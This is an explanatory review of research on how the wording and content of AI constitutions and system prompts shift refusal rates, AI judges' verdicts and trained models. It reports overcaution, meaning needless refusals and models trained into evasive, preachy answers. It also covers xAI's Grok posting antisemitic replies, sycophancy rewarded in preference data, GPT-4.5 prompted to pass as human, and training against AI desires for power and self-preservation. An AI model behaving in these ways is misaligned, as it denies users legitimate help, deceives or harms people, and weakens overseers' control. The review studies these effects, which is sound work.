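They gave these prompts to 13 models along with safe and unsafe requests. If a prompt raises the refusal rate, the model may have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory, separates these possibilities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

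$H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed $c$. It fell in all 13 models, from an average of 0.553 when the prompt put answering first to 0.302 when it put refusing first. For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.37, that change would raise refusals from about 74 to 81 percent of unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 percent of safe ones. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, but $d'$ hardly differed between the vaguest prompts (2.36) and the most detailed (2.41). Telling a model to be careful therefore tends to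 prevent some harmful answers but also cause some needless refusals.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. The evidence is limited for the strongest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Changing a system prompt's content can have larger effects on agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports how often six models kept their tool calls safe under different kinds of system prompt, including a neutral one and one that encouraged tool use. Claude's rate ranged from 74 to 95 percent across the prompts, and GPT-5.2's from 16 to 73 percent. For each of the other four models, the highest and lowest rates differed by 29 to 45 points.

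*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) recounts another large effect, from tests of whether people could tell GPT-4.5 from a human. A 187-word system prompt described a personality and a writing style, while a 21-word prompt only told the model to convince people that it was human. The longer prompt's success rate was 33.4 percentage points higher in one group of participants and 41.5 points higher in another. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, so the result shows how much more effective a prompt can be when it spells out how to behave.

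### Four medical constitutions

The closest thing to an experiment on whole constitutions comes from medicine. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models, most of them small by current standards, one of four system prompts. One prompt had no ethical content, one drew on the American Medical Association's code for doctors, one drew on the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, and one was a short safety prompt built around "first, do no harm".

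The models responded to the 400 clinical dilemmas in the MedDilemma dataset and 400 questions from an existing test, MedEthicsQA. The nine other models then scored each response from 0 to 2 on four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's own choices), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), and justice (fair treatment and access to care).

The WHO constitution helped nine of the ten models on the dilemmas but badly hurt the tenth, Llama 3 8B. The table lists Llama separately because a single average would obscure both results. The averages come from Yang and colleagues' scores for each model.

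| Principle | Nine models, no constitution | Nine models, WHO | Llama 3 8B, no constitution | Llama 3 8B, WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Non-maleficence | 1.78 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| Beneficence | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.37 |
| Justice | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.04 |

The nine models' beneficence scores barely changed, mainly because they started at 1.90 on a scale that stops at 2. To earn a high score, an answer has to promote the patient's welfare and give concrete, well-grounded advice, which is roughly what developers already train every assistant to do. Justice scores had six times as much room to rise. The justice criteria reward attention to scarce resources and vulnerable groups, which a sensible answer about one patient can easily leave out unless a constitution mentions them. The WHO text stresses autonomy and equal access, the two areas where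 scores rose most.

The ceiling explains most of the contrast, but perhaps not all. The principles look much more alike when gains are measured as a share of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Before rounding, the WHO constitution closed about a quarter of that gap for beneficence, a third for justice and nearly two-fifths for autonomy.

A higher justice score doesn't necessarily mean a fairer recommendation, either. The judges gave full marks when an answer addressed a point explicitly and with good reasons, so a model could raise its score by discussing fairness at more length while recommending the same treatment.

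A ceiling effect can't explain why Llama 3 8B lost 0.41 points on beneficence. Its other scores fell by similar amounts, which looks more like a general loss of quality than a change of priorities. On MedEthicsQA, the same constitution barely changed its overall score, from 1.70 to 1.72. Averaged over all ten models, the prompt about doing no harm also lowered autonomy scores on the dilemmas, from 1.64 to 1.58, and raised non-maleficence by only 0.02.

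Stronger models may react less to a change of constitution. Yang and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120B, which is much larger than the other ten models, and its overall score on the dilemmas stayed between 1.79 and 1.84 with every constitution. They recommend testing each constitution on the model before using it. Testing with 30 dilemmas led to the same choice of constitution as the full set of 400 about nine times in ten.

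### Finding the change that matters

The four medical prompts differ in length, tone and content, so the experiment can't show which sentence caused an effect. Researchers would need to make one small change at a time to find out.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated such a search at Google DeepMind in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt, including implied ones, then adds, removes or replaces one. For "a sheep in a grassy field", it might replace the sheep with a goat or remove the field. The model under study responds to the edited prompt, and an automatic scorer checks whether its behavior changed in the desired way.

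After many such edits, another procedure summarizes the results in a list of good and bad strategies for changing that model's behavior. The researchers call this list a "constitution", which is confusing here because it describes how the model reacts to edits, not how the model should behave.

The lists helped steer models' answers. In one test, a model edited how-to questions to get answers under 50 words, without knowing that limit. With up to four edits in a row, it succeeded with GPT-5 in 33 percent of cases without the list and 86 percent with it. In another test, where the goal was to make models fail at math problems, the list raised the success rate with GPT-5 from 13 to 62 percent. The lists also revealed differences between models. Adding irrelevant variables to a problem led GPT-5 to make mistakes but had little effect on OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

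Most of these edits change the content. Adding an exponent makes an equation harder for anyone, so the success rates are weak evidence of how sensitive models are to rewording that preserves meaning. A language model that used the lists to predict an edit's effect was also right only 67 to 78 percent of the time on the math task, where guessing would have been right about half the time.

Kalibhat and colleagues edited task prompts, but the same procedure should work for a system prompt. A tester would remove one line, rerun the same questions, then put the line back and move on to the next. But if two lines both encourage a model to copy the user's tone, removing either one may change nothing because the other still has that effect, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A careful tester would therefore also remove lines in pairs, or start from an empty prompt and add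 lines back.

### Grok, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI says it ran tests of this kind after a public failure. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model had nothing to do with the posts.

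Willison (2025) reproduced the part of the statement in which xAI described "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three instructions:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat what the post already contains.

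xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce any views a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The company removed the outdated code, rebuilt the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

The explanation is plausible, because a model that reflects the tone of a hateful thread will write something hateful, and the timing fits. It is still weaker evidence than a controlled test, because xAI made other changes to the prompt around the same time. The same update added other instructions, including one that called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for not caring whom you offend), according to *groks instructies*, a page that reposts xAI's thread. A few days earlier, over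 the July 4 weekend, xAI had updated Grok's public prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek noted.

Grok's recovery doesn't isolate the cause either. xAI changed the code and also gave Grok new instructions to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media are biased, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

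Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests exactly. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people didn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The statement didn't report how often Grok wrote such replies to the same posts with and without each line, which readers would need to know to judge how much each line mattered. During a live incident, people notice the worst replies without counting the ordinary ones, and users may change what they ask once the first screenshots spread. Musk put part of the blame on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that what users wrote mattered too.

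### From prompts to training

Principles used in training shape a model only through many examples or judgments, so rewording or reordering them may have a smaller or larger effect than it would in a prompt, or no effect.

Prompt experiments are most directly relevant to context distillation, because a rewording that changes the prompted answers also changes the training data. But developers often keep only the answers that fit the constitution, as Khursheed and colleagues did. If a model complies with one wording 90 percent of the time and with another 60 percent, the filtered examples may be similar for both wordings, with fewer for the second. When a wording makes the model refuse more readily, the extra refusals could survive the filter, since a cautious refusal may fit the constitution as well as a helpful answer does.

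Results about the length and order of prompts may not carry over to training at all. A model that can't follow 80 rules at once might still learn each of them from separate examples, especially if the judge is never given the rules as a list, as in the original Constitutional AI.

A null result from rewording a prompt is just as hard to apply to training. An experiment with a few hundred questions can easily miss a shift of one percentage point. A trained model could still learn that shift if it goes in the same direction across hundreds of thousands of training examples, though shifts that vary at random between examples would mostly cancel out.

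Prompt experiments also use finished models, already trained to follow instructions and hold certain values. *Mind the GAP* takes Claude's narrow range under different prompts as a sign that its safe behavior comes largely from training. If so, this steadiness is evidence of how strong that training was, but it doesn't show how the same sentences would have affected Claude if they had been part of the training.

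## Does the wording of a principle change an AI judge's verdicts?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the AI judge reads the principles but the model in training doesn't, so rewording a principle can affect that model only by changing which answer the judge prefers, or how strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the judge's probability of preferring an answer as a substitute for a person's, and that probability depends on the judge's entire prompt.

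### What the judge reads

A simplified judge prompt, close in form to the one Bai and colleagues used, looks like this:

```
A user sent this message to an AI assistant:
{question}

Compare the two answers below by this principle:
{principle}

Answer A: {first answer}
Answer B: {second answer}

The better answer is
```

A program fills in the four slots for each comparison. The principle is only one part of the text, and the fixed wording around it could also sway the judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had judges choose "the most helpful and honest response" for one task and the most harmful response for another.

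Lee and colleagues, at Google, also varied the other parts of the prompt. Their judges were versions of PaLM 2, which is long obsolete, but the experiment shows the choices a prompt writer faces. For each task, they measured how often the largest judge chose the same answer as people on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons.

| Judge prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
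| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasoning before the verdict | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning before the verdict | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

For summaries, the short instructions were only to choose the better one, while the detailed instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The detailed instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and adding eight to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent. Each task had a few thousand comparisons, so differences of less than a point mean little.

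As with refusal rates, a judge's average agreement can stay about the same even when many of its verdicts change. If agreement rises from 76.1 to 77.4 percent between two prompts, the judge may have switched its choice in only 1.3 percent of comparisons, or in as many as 46.5 percent if it never gets the same comparison wrong under both prompts.

The order of the answers affected the verdicts more than the instructions did. Lee and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. The largest judge chose the same position both times, and so a different answer, in 18 percent of pairs, while the smallest did so in 56 percent. In these cases, the largest judge nearly always favored the first position and the smaller ones the second. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. If answer A gets 0.7 when it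 comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.55.

Lee and colleagues also trained one summarizer on labels from the short instructions and another on labels from the detailed instructions with reasoning. People preferred the second summarizer's summaries 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues warn against generalizing from two models, and the prompts differed in content as well as wording.

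### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A good judge should give the same verdicts when a rule is reworded and different ones when the rule becomes stricter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested for both. Their judges read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then decided whether the behavior was safe.

The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that shouldn't change the judge's verdicts. They restructured its sentences, replaced phrases with others of equal force (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moved the exceptions out of the individual rules into a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold for a violation. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same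 risks.

The main tests used four small, cheap judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewrites with the same meaning flipped up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond those that flipped when the prompt stayed the same. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four judges. The switch from strict to lenient flipped 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

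Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about equally strongly to both kinds of edit and can't tell them apart. Their results seem to support a milder conclusion, since changing the content flipped several times as many verdicts as rewording did, and flipped them in the right direction. The 9.1 percent figure may also overstate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately made half the test cases in one of the two datasets ambiguous, compared with about a tenth in the full dataset. Even so, between 18 and 43 percent of the flips they observed came from rewrites that kept the same meaning, on cases that weren't ambiguous.

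A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra flips from these rewrites. That suggests better judges are less sensitive to wording, though Bellibatlu and colleagues found that larger models within a single family weren't reliably more stable. Developers who need millions of labels also have a reason to use small judges.

Rewording probably has the most effect where the judge has no clear preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's flip rates ranged from 0 to 46 percent across questions, with three knowledge questions at 0 to 4 percent and three coding questions at 28 to 46 percent. A synonym that slightly changes the judge's probabilities can easily overturn a verdict given with 51 percent probability, but not one given with 99 percent.

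### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores an answer against a list of criteria, as Khursheed and colleagues' judge did with their constitution, the order of the list can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six judges that work from a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. The judges favored scores listed in certain positions, though the favored positions differed between judges. The order of the criteria also had a statistically significant effect. As with swapped answers, averaging over balanced orders can separate the judge's assessment of the text from its position bias.

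*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and compared its scores under the original rubrics, the same rubrics with the criteria in reverse order, and a reworded version. Scores shifted more with methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than with a method that first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification. The differences between methods were smaller when the rubric was short and simple. A long constitution with overlapping principles is closer to the more complex rubrics, where the methods differed more.

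In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple predictor that saw the text of the rubric but not the answer guessed the judges' outputs better than chance. This is some evidence that judges' scores depend on the rubric in a way unrelated to the answer, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric, because few answers will meet a criterion such as "gives the exact dose for a child" and most will meet "is polite".

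### When reasonable readers disagree

Unlike the rule the judge has applied so far, many constitutional principles don't have a fairly settled meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentioned a citywide lockdown over a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When it was later told that time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. GPT-4 had applied the same law in opposite ways.

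To measure this kind of ambiguity, He and colleagues rephrased 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot answers in real conversations obeyed each rule. The researchers treated the models as a panel of reasonable interpreters. They tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

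For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel was split on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", it was split on more than 85 percent. That isn't surprising, since it is hard to tell how the rule applies to a response such as a soup recipe.

A split can mean a single dissenter, so He and colleagues also measured disagreement by its entropy:

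$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $s$ is a conversation and $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who give verdict $y$. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they divide evenly. A panel of five that splits four to one scores about 0.72.

The researchers tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. In one, they left the rule unchanged and told the judges how to interpret it. The instructions were to follow the literal text closely, to consider the rule's broader purpose, or to apply one of ten more specific conventions that courts use. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly the most, without guidance. Almost any convention made the judges more consistent on the rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

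Without guidance, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average, though most gave a narrow reading to a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. A developer who switches judge models may therefore get a different reading of the constitution without editing it.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues formed a panel by giving one judge model twelve different reading instructions. A smaller model proposed revisions, and an automatic procedure favored those that produced the least disagreement. The table shows the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

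| Original: the response must... | Rewritten: the response must... | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect the right to" free thought, expression and religion | not contain anything "that violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
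| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large drops. The panel would score 0.413 if one of the twelve interpreters dissented on every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented on about 8 percent of conversations and all twelve agreed on the rest.

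At least part of the gain in the first three rows probably comes from the new rules requiring less. The soup recipe does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the original rule, but everyone would pass it under the new one because it plainly doesn't "promote or condone" torture. However, when He and colleagues had seven people compare the old and new rules, most saw no substantial shift in meaning for the versions in the table. He and colleagues also caution that a more consistent rule isn't necessarily closer to what its author wanted.

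The panel's disagreement may overstate the problem for the original Constitutional AI, whose judge compared two answers and didn't have to decide whether either one complied. But when a principle is irrelevant to both answers, such as a principle about torture applied to two soup recipes, it gives the judge no reason to choose either one. The choice must then depend on something else, perhaps the tone or order of the answers.

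### Longer definitions

A developer can write longer rules when short ones leave too much open. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with a separate "constitution" for each category. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and contains required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

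Six models labeled real conversations under both versions. The table shows how often five of them disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether a user intended harassment.

| Model | Disagreements per 1,000, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000, full constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |
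| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's 57-fold drop is the largest in the study. The gains were smaller for hate speech, where even a paragraph left little room for disagreement. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, seems to have had trouble with the long text. In nearly all of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not, often after matching a harmful keyword and ignoring the exclusion that followed.

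Some of the improvement in agreement may come simply from the models flagging very few conversations. They flag few because the harassment constitution allows a flag only when every required element is clearly present. Two models that each flag 2 conversations in 1,000 can disagree on at most 4. Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem with rare labels.

Results from a test set with far more harmful requests are more reassuring. Three leading models and three human annotators labeled the same requests using the same constitutions. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed with each other on 301 requests per 1,000, and the models on 84. For harassment the gap was small, with 43 for the people and 38 for the models. The people often relied on intuition where the constitution had an explicit rule. In one case, three out of four didn't flag a question about downloading a copyrighted movie for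 free, although the constitution lists piracy as a crime.

The strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the real conversations. In a sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model typically cited a real provision, but not the same one. For example, a conversation about a slur might fall under both a rule against slurs and an exception for education. Longer definitions settle many cases, but they also create new ways for two provisions to conflict.

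This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues, who gained little from detailed instructions. They measured whether the judge agreed with people's existing preferences, while Berlin and Swanda mostly measured whether judges agreed with one another. A detailed text can lead judges to agree on its author's definition without bringing their verdicts closer to what most people would choose.

Berlin and Swanda's edits also changed what the rules required. Their first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and the judge using it missed 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Later versions added rulings on other questions, such as how to treat quoted threats, and the share of harassment cases the judge missed fell from 65 to 48 percent. They didn't test phrasing or order separately, so their results support the value of specific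 content rather than any particular wording.

### The size of a content effect

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful measure of how far a judge's verdicts can move when the principles ask for something different, although the models it used are old. The study reversed the usual procedure by starting from people's choices between pairs of answers and working out a constitution that would explain them.

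A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that might account for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure groups near-duplicates, keeps one from each group, tests how well each principle predicts the choices, and puts the best few into a constitution. A judge then receives this constitution and the two answers. (Its prompt has no slot for the question, and it must choose at random if no rule applies.)

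Findeis and colleagues applied this to two groups of people from different parts of the world whose preferences differed from the average. Group A particularly liked one small model's answers, and group B particularly disliked another's. The constitutions for group A favored concise answers, while those for group B often asked for more detail. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with each group's choices this often:

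| Whose choices | With group A's constitution | With no constitution | With group B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 38% | 57% | 61% |

Replacing one constitution with the other changed agreement by 27 percentage points on group A's choices and 24 on group B's. These changes are far larger than those paraphrases caused in Weng and colleagues' tests, though the measures and models differ. The comparison probably overstates agreement under the matching constitutions, because Findeis and colleagues derived them from the same pairs they used for testing. Group A had only 30 pairs, so 27 points is about eight verdicts.

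In a more robust test using separate data, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of ordinary human preferences, derived a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 percent with one. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, given constitutions that GPT-4o had written, improved only from 36 to 39 percent. So a constitution's content can have a very large effect, but only on a judge that can apply principles contrary to its training.

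When the choices weren't reversed, GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution (73 percent) than with one (68 percent). The judge already favored the answers most people prefer, so five short rules didn't help. Paraphrasing a principle like "choose the most helpful answer" may change few verdicts because the judge would choose much the same answers without the principle.

### Different constitutions, same choices

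Findeis and colleagues repeated their procedure on different random samples of the unreversed data and got different constitutions. Three of the six contained principles favoring verbose or redundant answers, and one contained a principle favoring concise ones. The first principle in the best-performing constitution was to select the response that "includes redundant information". Nobody would put that in a real constitution, and the people who made the choices probably weren't following it. It may fit their choices because longer answers often contain more useful detail as well as more repetition.

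Several different explanations can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose that people chose the shorter answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and that in the same 90 pairs the shorter answer also made fewer unsupported claims. "Choose the shorter answer" and "choose the better-supported answer" then fit the choices equally well, but they lead to opposite verdicts on a pair with a short false answer and a long, carefully sourced one. More pairs like the first hundred wouldn't help to decide between the two principles, because that requires pairs in which the shorter answer is the worse-supported one.

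This limits what anyone can infer from a judge's verdicts. As Findeis and colleagues stress, a constitution that reproduces people's choices doesn't show what those people had in mind. Similarly, two wordings that produce identical verdicts on a test set may produce different verdicts on other cases. A test of a rewording therefore needs cases where the plausible readings conflict.

The ambiguity also affects training. A preference model is trained only on the judge's verdicts, so it could learn to prefer shorter responses even if the judge was choosing the better-supported ones. For this reason, Findeis and colleagues treat an undesirable principle that fits the data as a warning, even if no annotator used it.

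## Does a trained model change when principles are added, removed or replaced?

A different constitution can reverse many of an AI judge's verdicts, but those verdicts affect the final model only through a preference model trained on them. The effect on the final model could be smaller or larger than the effect on the verdicts, or indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between training runs. To measure it, researchers have to train a model on each constitution.

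### More principles, or fewer

In a controlled comparison, Bai and colleagues found that using more principles in the critique stage did not improve harmlessness. But they scored the revised answers, not separate models trained on them. They also expected a larger set of principles to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure variety.

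"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that mixing principles made the preference model more robust, but this is only an impression, since the paper gives no figures for the difference. The researchers also rewrote some principles because, after too much reinforcement learning, the models scolded people who asked harmful questions or reassured them excessively. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

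Three of the judge's sixteen principles contain language meant to prevent this. Under one, the judge should choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Behavior seemed to improve after Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles, which is plausible because a judge told only to choose the least harmful answer isn't instructed to penalize lecturing. But they also experimented with how they turned the judge's probabilities into training labels, and they didn't report results for the old and new principles side by side, so we can't tell how much the rewriting helped.

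The number of principles probably matters more when they overlap less. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen qualities, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and combined their scores. As Williams removed qualities, starting with the lowest-weighted, the combined score became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred. Bai and colleagues' principles overlap so much that removing one leaves many similar ones, whereas no other quality on Williams's list directly checks the facts if factuality is removed.

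People preferred a Llama 2 model trained on Williams's combined score to one trained in the original way, by a large margin, but Williams tested the shorter lists only on the preference models. Predicting people's choices is also an imperfect goal. The best-fitting weights rewarded sycophancy because people in the data tended to choose the more flattering answer. Ignoring sycophancy made the predictions slightly worse but might well make a trained model better.

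The most direct way to learn what a principle contributes is to leave it out and train again. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) did this with four "principles" that are ways of framing a math problem, such as mentioning a penalty or including an instruction to think step by step. Removing the penalty made a small Qwen model moderately worse at math, while removing the instruction made almost no difference. But each removal also cut the training set from 360 examples to 270, so some of the loss may come from having less data. A similar test of principles of conduct should keep the amount of data the same.

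### Five traits and the good of humanity

Kundu and colleagues ran a cleaner test when they asked whether one general principle could replace many specific ones. They chose five traits they didn't want a model to express: a desire for power, for self-preservation, or to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. For each trait, a language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions, such as "How would you like to become more influential?" A model with 6.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each question. A judge model with 175 billion parameters then chose the better answer according to a principle drawn at random from four for that trait.

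The four principles for a trait differed in meaning, not just wording. One principle on identity favors answers with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", which seems to conflict with another that favors answers that avoid implying "a persistent identity across time". A third favors the answer that best fits the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than most people think.

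The researchers then had the judge re-evaluate the same questions and answers using the nine wordings of the general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They trained one preference model on each of the two sets of verdicts. These models differed only in the principles behind their data, which makes this one of the few clean comparisons of constitutions in training. The researchers also trained a third preference model on the general principle, with 97,706 new questions about a wider range of traits.

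Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, and counted how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The specific principles did best on average, but the general principle came close on several traits. It did poorly on identity, where the model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers suspect that an AI's sense of identity has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. Someone who loves humanity could easily see nothing wrong with a chatbot that says it has a self, so a developer who objects to such claims needs a specific principle against them.

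For ordinary harm, however, the general principle produced better preference models, even when the training questions and answers were the same. This was true both on 500 pairs of answers where four people had agreed which was less harmful and on another 438 pairs that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference model trained on the specific principles also marked down expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which were outside those principles' subjects. But it learned less about toxic or illegal content, which none of the specific principles mentioned.

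The general principle worked well only in the largest preference model. Smaller ones, with up to 52 billion parameters, learned to spot ordinary harm fairly well but missed most of the subtler traits. The judge was the same throughout, so the limit came from the preference models that learned from its verdicts rather than from how the judge applied the principle.

The model that wrote the answers also mattered. With the specific principles and the judge held fixed, preference models learned more from answers by the 6.4-billion-parameter model than from answers by models with 22 or 175 billion. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small model's two answers often differ in meaning, while a large model's may differ only in style. If both answers politely decline any interest in power, the judge has no basis for choosing between them on a principle about power. Rewriting that principle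 would then barely change the training data.

### From the preference model to the conversation

Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three language models with 175 billion parameters each. The first was trained with a preference model built much like the original Constitutional AI's, the second with the general principle and human judgments of helpfulness, and the third with the general principle alone. All three started from the same partly trained model and were trained on the same questions.

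People who chatted with the models found the second model about as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless. The third model became evasive after about 250 training steps and began many answers with "I am not designed to". Human judgments of helpfulness prevented this evasiveness in the second model, without any change to the principle.

How safe the third model looked depended on the measure. It was the safest of the three by an automatic harmfulness score, but the people who compared the models rated it lower as its training went on. Their instructions were to penalize evasion when both answers were harmless.

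The models also talked about themselves differently. Asked whether it had a right to self-identity, the regular Constitutional AI model wrote that AI systems have "some basic rights to define a sense of self". The model trained on the general principle and helpfulness denied having any such rights. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution, because three other differences could have contributed. The harmlessness labels for the regular model came from prompts designed to provoke toxic or illegal answers, not from questions about AI identity. A different model wrote the answers, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before it chose.

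As a side effect, both models trained on the general principle answered "No" to nearly every question of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" In longer answers, they explained that an AI shouldn't express opinions on matters such as immigration. None of the nine wordings calls for political neutrality, but several describe an AI without interests of its own as preferable, and the judge or the trained model may have extended that idea to political opinions. Kundu and colleagues warn that a general principle leaves the AI to interpret it and can fail in unpredictable ways. They think both general and specific principles are useful, and that specific ones give finer control.

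Later work on a mental-health chatbot also favors specific principles. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) compared models trained with four specific principles, vaguer principles, a mixture of the two, or no principles, and scored their answers against five guidelines.

| Principles used in training | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.74 |
| All vague | 18.29 |
| Two specific, two vague | 19.45 |
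| All specific | 24.08 |

Making only two of the four principles vague removed 80 percent of the specific set's advantage over the vague one. Either those two principles accounted for most of the advantage, or the specific principles work better in combination. According to the study, explicit language led to more consistent responses to people in crisis and more reliable mention of places to get help. This is partly a difference in content, not just wording, because a principle that names a kind of help requires more than one that recommends being supportive. Model size also mattered, since a three-billion-parameter model with no principles scored 19.92, higher than the model trained on vague ones.

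### A constitution from the public

In the best-known experiment on replacing a whole constitution, Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) first asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

The voters fell into two groups with somewhat different opinions. To avoid simply adopting the larger group's views, the researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group $g$ would agree with it:

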